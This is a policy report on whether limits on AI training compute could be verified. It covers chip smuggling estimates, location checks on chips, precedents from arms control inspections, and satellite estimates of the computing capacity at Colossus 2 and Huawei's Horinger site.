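For the first estimate, the researchers added up public allegations from court documents and journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions, the total is 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, which is Epoch AI's median assumption. It is about 160,000 at a rate of 80% and 1.3 million at a rate of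 10%.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed one, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect an estimated 25% and 33% of cases. Two cases also account for almost nine tenths of the alleged total in the database. One involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. The other involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom the US Justice Department accuses of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.

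The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, they ranged from 38 to 150 sellers and from about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. The median result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Other researchers have reached similar figures. The table gives each median in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI converts them, with the 90% range in brackets.

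| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI took its model of the Chinese market partly from the same source. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that this data was probably unreliable.

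Customs data provides a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may be innocent, for example if the two countries classified servers differently. The comparison only requires two governments to record the same trade separately, so it can be made without an informant or access to a data centre.

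C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found evidence of chip diversion in government records covering just six months. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it concludes that the true volume is almost certainly higher.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000-chip difference is roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three clusters that could each complete a 10^26 run in 96 days. Nvidia knew what it had sold and could inspect the sites, which is more than most foreign verifiers could expect.

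A shortfall does not prove that the chips went to China. Under Epoch AI's model, Megaspeed may have diverted none of them, and the company denies wrongdoing.

The investigation was slow. American authorities opened it in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. The case drew far more attention in November 2026, after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive.

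On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them anything under American export control. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will normally refuse one. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a weaker claim than that diversion took place. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Alibaba owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, and plans to contest the listing.

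About 18 months passed between the request for Nvidia's records and the listing. A cluster built from missing chips could have completed five 96-day training runs in that time. The investigators were preparing a criminal case, which may require more proof than a decision to confront another government. But the delay suggests that an agreement could not easily rely on trade enforcement for the timely warning it needs.

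The listing may also add little. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council, objects that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed specifically, so the listing alone would not stop the company from getting chips made in Taiwan. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) quotes him as saying that the listing has no effect. That seems too strong for Megaspeed's overall position, because the rule of 16 November separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to the three countries where all seven companies are based.

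### Checking where a chip is

Diversion would be easier to detect if sellers could locate their chips after delivery. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from the server.

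Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question left, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so

distance ≤ 200 km × 5 = 1,000 km.

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delay. But a cautious verifier would allow for radio links, where signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, and raise the limit to 1,500 km. Mainland China is farther than that from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. A test from Bangkok would require a faster reply, since the Chinese border is just over 800 km away.

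An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply rules out distant locations. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the cause may just be a congested network. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply reduces false alarms. The test assumes that the key has stayed inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

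Nvidia already runs a commercial location tool called Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI would have to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes this a substantial trial, but that is less than 2% of the number Nvidia is likely to make in 2026 alone.

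Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. It had not become law by 1 December 2026, when Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were circulating a revised version of its provisions for inclusion in the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions to that bill.

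The chip industry's main objection has been about security. Nvidia has argued publicly against building back doors or remote "kill switches" into chips because hackers or hostile governments could use them too. This argument is strong against a switch that disables a chip, but weaker against a signed reply that only reveals the chip's location. Nvidia's own requirement suggests that it accepts the distinction, at least for software it controls.

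China has raised a similar concern as a buyer. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing's objections matter little for a chip that is supposed to stay in Malaysia, but they would become far more important under an agreement that placed such checks inside China, because a government that distrusted an American tool could tell its companies to buy Huawei chips instead.

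Even a perfect location check does not show what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip in Johor could pass every location check while its owner rented it illegally to a Chinese developer, or while an American developer used it for an untested training run.

### What chip controls leave out

The simplest way to get a capable model without many controlled chips is to download one. The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for model weights covered only closed models, and the November 2026 rule removed that export classification, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Export controls on weights would in any case not affect models that Chinese companies publish themselves, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Chip controls still limit how many copies of a downloaded model a company can run at once.

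A developer can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through its answers, a method known as distillation. The developer collects a large number of the model's outputs and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters and each token of text. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of answers would therefore take

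6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 operations,

which is about one part in 17,000 of the 10^26 threshold. A group of 750 H100s, the most that a Chinese company could rent from a data centre without triggering the new licence requirement, could do it in under six hours.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the starting model, which must already be fairly capable but could be an open one. Distillation may also transfer only part of what the original model can do. The company that runs the original can look for and block suspicious customers, so controlling distillation is more a matter of account security than of export control. A compute threshold would not cover distillation at all unless the rule counted the operations that went into the earlier models.

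In the longer term, China's own chip production limits American leverage. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, when the main constraint will become the performance of Huawei's chips, which would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

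One per cent of Nvidia's expected 2026 production is about 230,000 H100-equivalents, still enough for seven clusters of 30,000. Huawei has also benefited from past enforcement failures. According to the Institute for Progress, it used shell companies to buy from TSMC more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. BIS has since tightened the checks that chip factories must run on their customers.

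The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the decision to allow sales of better chips, the H200s, to China would help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of compute in the short term, but did not appear to be changing China's push to replace American technology.

### Slowing a rival without knowing what it is doing

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and companies would hardly have paid 50% to 100% above the manufacturer's price for hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips if they could easily have bought enough legally. How much the shortage has reduced the capability of their models is harder to estimate, since nobody can observe what they would have built without it.

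The United States can slow a rival by blocking chip shipments without knowing how the rival uses its other chips. An agreement to limit training runs requires that knowledge, and the enforcement record suggests that the United States does not have it. Epoch AI's range for the number of smuggled chips spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 40 clusters of 30,000. American intelligence agencies may have better estimates, but they would still need to establish what the chips were being used for.

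Strict export controls on chips can make a rival's compute harder to track. A licensed sale leaves a record of the buyer and the quantity, and its terms can require the buyer to report more. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them, and Huawei chips may never appear in American records. But looser controls would give a verifier more chips to track, so better records might not make the overall task easier.

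Washington could offer to license more chips to Chinese companies that declare where the chips are and allow checks. Under the H200 terms, buyers must already screen their remote users, which is a small step in that direction. But China would have to agree, and its restrictions on the H20 suggest that an offer of American chips may not be enough to persuade it.

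## What arms control history shows about observing compliance

Governments have worked on ways to check each other's compliance with weapons agreements since the 1950s, with mixed results. Four questions about each treaty help explain why: what did the verifier count, could it see this without consent, what access did it get, and which violations did it find or miss?

### The 1963 test ban

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris, which drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it. An underground explosion mostly produces a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. In 1958 experts from East and West designed a detection network with 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. They still concluded that inspectors would have to visit some sites, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. American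 underground tests then showed that the recommended ways of telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than the experts had believed.

By April 1963 much of the argument was over the number of inspections allowed each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. The United States and Britain wanted seven, down from about twenty, according to a joint letter from their leaders in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev often treated anything above three as spying. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, after two informal conversations held without an interpreter, the Soviets believed that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but the American negotiator insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten.

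American officials held that science should determine the number, and better data did help lower it. But Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept.

In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Within ten days the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides believed they could detect them without inspectors. They left out underground tests, which then became routine. A limit on AI that covered only the largest data centres, because those are the easiest to see, would similarly encourage developers to move to smaller ones.

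The treaty did forbid underground tests that sent radioactive debris across a border, and both superpowers had leaks that other countries detected. American monitors collected debris from a Soviet test in January 1965, and particles from an American test reached Canada in December 1970. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments came to handle such cases privately, under what one American official called a "gentlemen's agreement". They also disagreed about whether escaping gas counted as debris. Detection therefore led to quiet protests and no penalty. France and China never signed the treaty, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

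The organisation behind the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the CTBTO, has built a much stronger network of some 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The treaty has never entered into force, so the CTBTO cannot yet send inspectors to a suspected site.

### Missiles

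The first Soviet-American limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other unilateral monitoring, because Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. This was workable because silos are large and stay in one place. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website, puts the number to be destroyed at 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Each state told the other where its missiles were and let inspectors check. FAS counts 452 inspections by the American agency responsible. The inspectors' work was simple, mainly counting objects and measuring their length.

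One factory, at Votkinsk near the Urals, needed closer attention. It had made the banned SS-20 missile and was now making the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from the outside, as the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Baker notes that such monitors could not enter the factory they watched.

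The later START treaties on long-range weapons brought inspectors closer to military secrets. The first treaty assigned each type of launcher a fixed number of warheads, so inspectors could count launchers instead of warheads. New START, signed in 2010, limited deployed warheads directly, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

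Inspectors visited only declared sites, while satellites and spies searched for secret ones. Across these treaties, Baker finds one allegation of a serious secret violation. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was good enough, but monitoring did not restore compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that a November 2016 meeting on the dispute made no progress. The United States later withdrew from the treaty.

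Inspections also last only as long as the host consents. Russia stopped carrying out New START's verification provisions in 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the US or Russian arsenals.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

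The IAEA's inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to build weapons. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample it, usually every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of enough to make one weapon, which it puts at 8 kg for plutonium.

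Random sampling makes this affordable, and it would work well for chips. Suppose a state declares 1.74 million chips and has secretly moved 30,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random from the list, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − (1 − 30,000/1,740,000)^n,

which passes 90% at *n* = 133. The inspectors would need to identify individual chips reliably, and a missing one might only be away for repair. But they could check a huge inventory without visiting most of it.

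Inspectors who sample from a state's list cannot find what the state left off it, and the original safeguards failed this way. After the Gulf War of 1991, the world learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. The safeguards also missed secret facilities that Iran, Libya and Syria built. Negotiators had designed the safeguards for declared sites. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would report secret plants, that few states could build a whole fuel cycle alone, and that governments would never accept inspectors with broader access.

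The response to Iraq was the Additional Protocol, whose standard text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it must report nuclear-related activities, such as making centrifuges, and let inspectors take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state cannot give access to the requested location, it can offer a nearby one. The protocol is optional, and by 2021 it was in force alongside full safeguards in 132 states. For 60 of these, the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities.

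In Iran, samples taken under the protocol revealed man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Other governments had tipped off the IAEA about at least some of these sites, and Baker considers such tips irreplaceable. The agency turned one government's suspicion into a finding that others could believe. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies in the same way, but its inspectors would have a harder job on site. A training run leaves no such particles, and the host could erase the traces it does leave, which are mostly digital.

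### Chemical and biological weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare and destroy their chemical weapons while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the process. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection". According to Baker and colleagues, no member has ever demanded one.

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 26 problems that inspectors had found in Syria's declarations since 2014, seven of which they had resolved by March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the former government's programme. Under the new government, inspectors visited 20 of them in a year. In January 2026 they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that they had first heard about five months earlier.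 Although the new government was largely cooperative, the cylinders were gone by the time inspectors arrived. Syrian officials reported that the cylinders had left the base in December and ended up in a scrapyard.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have asked for a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. The OPCW's staff have no authority to act on their own initiative when members make allegations, such as the recent ones about Sudan.

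The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification system, and Baker and colleagues describe it as notoriously violated. Compliance is very hard to observe because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Verification also met political opposition, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a proposed inspection protocol because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Daley adds that governments disagreed over biodefence and export controls.

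| | What verifiers counted | Visible without consent | Access granted | Violations found or missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 test ban | Nuclear explosions | Yes, except many underground | None | Leaks of debris found, then mostly kept quiet |
| INF and START | Missiles, launchers and warheads | Silos yes, warheads no | Declared sites and factory gates | One serious alleged violation, found by the United States |
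| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material | Only in part | Declared sites, and many others under the Additional Protocol | Iraq's secret programme missed, Iran's undeclared uranium found |
| Chemical weapons | Declared weapons and plants | Only in part | Declared sites, with challenge inspections never used | Gaps in Syria's declaration found, most still unresolved |
| Biological weapons | Nothing | Rarely | None as a matter of routine | Major violations, with no inspectorate to find them |

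### How training compute scores

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table scores training compute on each condition from 0 (about as unfavorable for verification as biological weapons) to 2 (about as favorable as missiles).

| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An object to count | Missiles on an agreed list | Biological agents | 2 |
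| A production bottleneck | The factory gate at Votkinsk | Syria's 100 or more possible locations | 1 |
| Permitted use looks different from forbidden use | Tests above ground | Fermenters | 1 |
| Access that protects other secrets | Covered warheads | Drug companies' laboratories | 1 |
| Time to respond | Inspections timed to the nuclear material | The missing cylinders near Aleppo | 0 |

Chips are very well suited to counting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives this as one reason regulators favour compute, along with the visibility of large training sites and the possibility of denying people chips. There are millions of chips, compared with only thousands of missiles in arms control, but sampling largely solves this problem.

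The manufacturing bottleneck would have scored 2 if monitoring had begun earlier. In principle, monitors could record every advanced chip that leaves TSMC's factories, much as US inspectors monitored missiles leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. But that treaty began with an exchange of complete lists, whereas millions of AI chips are already in use without any shared register, and smugglers have diverted several hundred thousand. Huawei's separate supply chain is also growing. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari also warns that manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for much longer.

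Telling permitted from forbidden use is difficult because the same chips train models and run them. Software can often recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, but Ansari found no systematic test of whether it still works when the operator is trying to disguise the job. The 1963 negotiators could not reliably tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, so they banned both. An AI agreement could likewise limit every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, though this would also prevent some harmless runs.

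States have disclosed more about their nuclear sites than one might expect. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and nearly all states disclose their nuclear power sites to the IAEA. Baker concludes that secrecy need not be a worse obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, if someone develops a way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. That condition is hard to meet. A soft cover is enough to hide a warhead from inspectors, but an inspection device inside a data centre might copy files, and rival governments have not accepted any tested equivalent of the cover. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for verifying a treaty is also the least mature.

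Time is the worst problem because the 29-day run on 100,000 chips could fit between two monthly inspections. Unlike destroying a missile, destroying the finished model would achieve little if the state had already copied it. Only continuous monitoring would raise this score.

### Borrowing from the inspectorates

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a global "pause button", treats the IAEA and the OPCW as the strongest precedents for AI. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, Krawec (2026) assesses how 24 of the IAEA's tools might transfer to AI, discussing three in detail. For each tool, she considers how technically complex an AI version would be, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

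The most feasible measure is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible, since they already publish some information about their models. Inventories of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

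These ratings describe how easy a tool is to start using, and ranking the tools by how much assurance they give would nearly reverse the order. Inventories are the foundation of nuclear safeguards, while a public database would contain few traces of a secret training run. Krawec proposes comparing different kinds of information, as the IAEA does, so that a false statement in one can be checked against the others. National laws could supply some of the missing inventories before any international body exists.

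Andersson Sundén and colleagues started from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. These figures describe what governments agreed to and don't measure how well each arrangement catches cheating.

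The Uppsala team proposes a new organisation with a global monitoring network as its first layer. The network would draw on data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would follow up anomalies and routinely visit the most important sites. Unusually, certain anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

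The proposal to trigger inspections automatically is a sensible response to the unused powers of the chemical weapons treaty, but it revives an old dispute. In the test ban talks, the United States wanted fact-finding to be as automatic as possible, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto. The later comprehensive test ban treaty settled on a vote, in which 30 of 51 council members must approve an inspection. Governments that insisted on a vote before inspectors could look for a nuclear explosion may not let an algorithm send inspectors into a data centre. Automatic triggers would also send inspectors out on every false alarm, and the proposal leaves calibrating the triggers for later work.

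Staffing AI inspections would be hard too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Whether the comparison with weapons holds

The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to apply the counting and capping of arms control to AI. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the heavy investment by the United States and China to AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which a state would have to forgo if it held back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors take physical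 readings that experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable measurement can yet reveal that an AI system will cause harm.

The difficulty of measuring a model's danger is a good reason not to base a treaty on it. That difficulty matters less for a limit on compute, since chips and power supplies are physical. Commercial use does not rule out inspection either, because the IAEA has inspected the commercial nuclear industry for decades. But a nuclear power station has far fewer uses than a data centre, and the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a worried industry can hinder an agreement on inspection.

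Daley replies that the analogy is "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can borrow arms control's questions about what a verifier must observe, who has to reveal it, what else this exposes and whether the warning would come in time, without assuming that AI resembles a missile. He accepts that the strategic side may not carry over. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides being roughly equal and equally vulnerable, whereas a state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has little reason to sign an agreement.

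The reply works for the checklist above, which would apply to any technology. It works less well for the complaint about speed, because verification methods themselves took a long time to develop. The IAEA agreed its standard inspection terms thirteen years after its founding, and scientists spent two decades testing ideas for the comprehensive test ban. Baker finds that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, which supports starting with a modest one. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months, so a modest system might be out of date before anyone could improve it.

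These five cases cannot show which condition mattered most, because missiles met nearly all the conditions and biological weapons almost none. The cases are also not a random sample. Governments tend to sign treaties whose terms they expect to be able to accept, and the sample leaves out weapons on which they never reached an agreement.

The successes are also hard to interpret, because nobody can count undetected violations. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, but each has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that catches half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three.

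## What can be seen from outside a country's data centres

The biggest AI data centres are hard to hide and can't be moved, and researchers with no access to them now estimate how much computing power they hold. Commercial satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so small research groups can afford to monitor these sites without the host country's cooperation. Intelligence agencies can add better images and human sources, so a government can probably learn more than the public estimates show.

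### From a satellite image to operations per day

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers compile a public database of large AI data centres. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a grid substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with pixels of about 30 cm or less.

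Cooling fans visible from outside a data centre can be used to estimate its power use, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the type, number and size of the cooling units, using formulas fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, it estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies about 212 MW. The cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch AI divides by an overhead factor to get the power available to the computing hardware (the "IT power").

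Permits and power connections provide separate estimates of a data centre's power capacity. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need a permit that states the number and size of their generators. At Colossus 1, an AI data centre in Memphis, the local utility said that one substation would supply 150 MW. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists inferred from satellite images that a second substation of about the same size would supply a similar amount. This matched the utility's plans.

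The next step, estimating the number of chips from the power, is harder because no image shows what kind of chip is inside. If nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then divides the IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the other hardware. By Epoch AI's estimates, a megawatt of Nvidia hardware at Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, does about 2.5 times as much computing as a megawatt of Huawei hardware, so mistaking one for the other would throw off the result by that factor. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the data sheet, the share of that speed achieved in training and the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the operations per day.

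| Step | Evidence | Main assumption | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the site | News, permits, images | Someone has mentioned it, or it looks like a data centre | Unknown for sites that nobody mentions |
| Cooling capacity | Type, number and size of units | The operator runs them at a typical setting | Up to 2 times either way on paper, less in practice |
| IT power | Cooling, generators, substations | The equipment outside matches the hardware inside | Within 1.4 times in 80% of cases |
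| Number of chips | Chip sales and ownership | The owner installed what it was buying at the time | About 2.5 times if Huawei and Nvidia are confused |
| Operations per day | Data sheets | Training achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak | Up to 2 times too low if training uses 8-bit arithmetic |

Checks against known sites are fairly encouraging. Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true figure, and its other estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But the researchers had tuned their model on this reference data, so errors could be larger at new sites. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Using several sources helps catch such mistakes. Six estimates of the total power of each building at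 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

### How long Colossus 2 would need for a 10^26 run

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, at 946 MW of IT power from June 2026. The number comes mainly from a stock market filing in which SpaceX described about 440,000 Nvidia processors, installed in stages, whose servers would draw at least 830 MW. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment to reach 946 MW.

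The images confirmed that the company had carried out its plan. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, so an observer without the filing could have come within about 10% of the published figure. But the researchers had the filing when they interpreted the images, which made their task easier than assessing a site whose owner has disclosed nothing.

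At their peak, the processors can perform 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. The 40% assumption used earlier for 16-bit arithmetic corresponds to a fifth of this 8-bit peak, so the site could do

2.2 × 10^21 × 0.2 × 86,400 = 3.8 × 10^25 useful operations a day.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take 2.6 days at the site, or between 1.9 and 3.7 days allowing only for the error in the power estimate. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic, which could halve the time, but a cluster this large may not sustain the assumed efficiency, which would lengthen it. By December, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, enough to finish the run in about two days.

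These times assume that the whole site is working on one model. Anthropic, the coding tool company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division all use Colossus 2, and the images do not show how they divide it. Even with a perfect estimate of capacity, a verifier could not tell whether a forbidden run took place there in a given week.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because Epoch AI had to infer how many chips it contains. *Huawei Horinger* traces its construction from October 2023, when land clearing began. The researchers judged that the first building was operating by June 2025, partly from coloured streaks on the cooling fans. These streaks appear when fans are turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above the same building, while another building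 had no vapour and a crane still over it. By August three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

The institute's November 2026 report on the site, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Horinger had 18% as much power, but Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of power. Using the later estimate for Colossus 2 would reduce the 7% to about 5.5%. Still, if Huawei's chips trained as efficiently as the calculation for Colossus 2 assumes, Horinger could complete a 10^26 run in about 36 days.

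Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI put the cooling capacity of four buildings, one of them not yet operating, at 286 MW. Estimates based on the substation and the backup generators were 304 MW and 230 MW respectively. The three figures agree reasonably well, but they describe what the site could support, not what Huawei has installed.

Epoch AI therefore multiplied the capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks across the wider Horinger district. The three operating buildings would hold the equivalent of about 107,000 H100s if Huawei's own racks were full, and about 53,000 if half were empty. The images don't show how full the racks are or which chips they contain. Epoch AI inferred that the chips were about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.

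Official figures do not resolve the question either. ABC Color (2026) quotes Chinese documents that give the whole district 146,000 petaflops of AI computing power (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. The two figures are compatible if the officials counted 16-bit operations, because Huawei's campus would then account for about 80,000 petaflops of the district's total. A treaty that required states to declare their computing power would have to specify the type of arithmetic.

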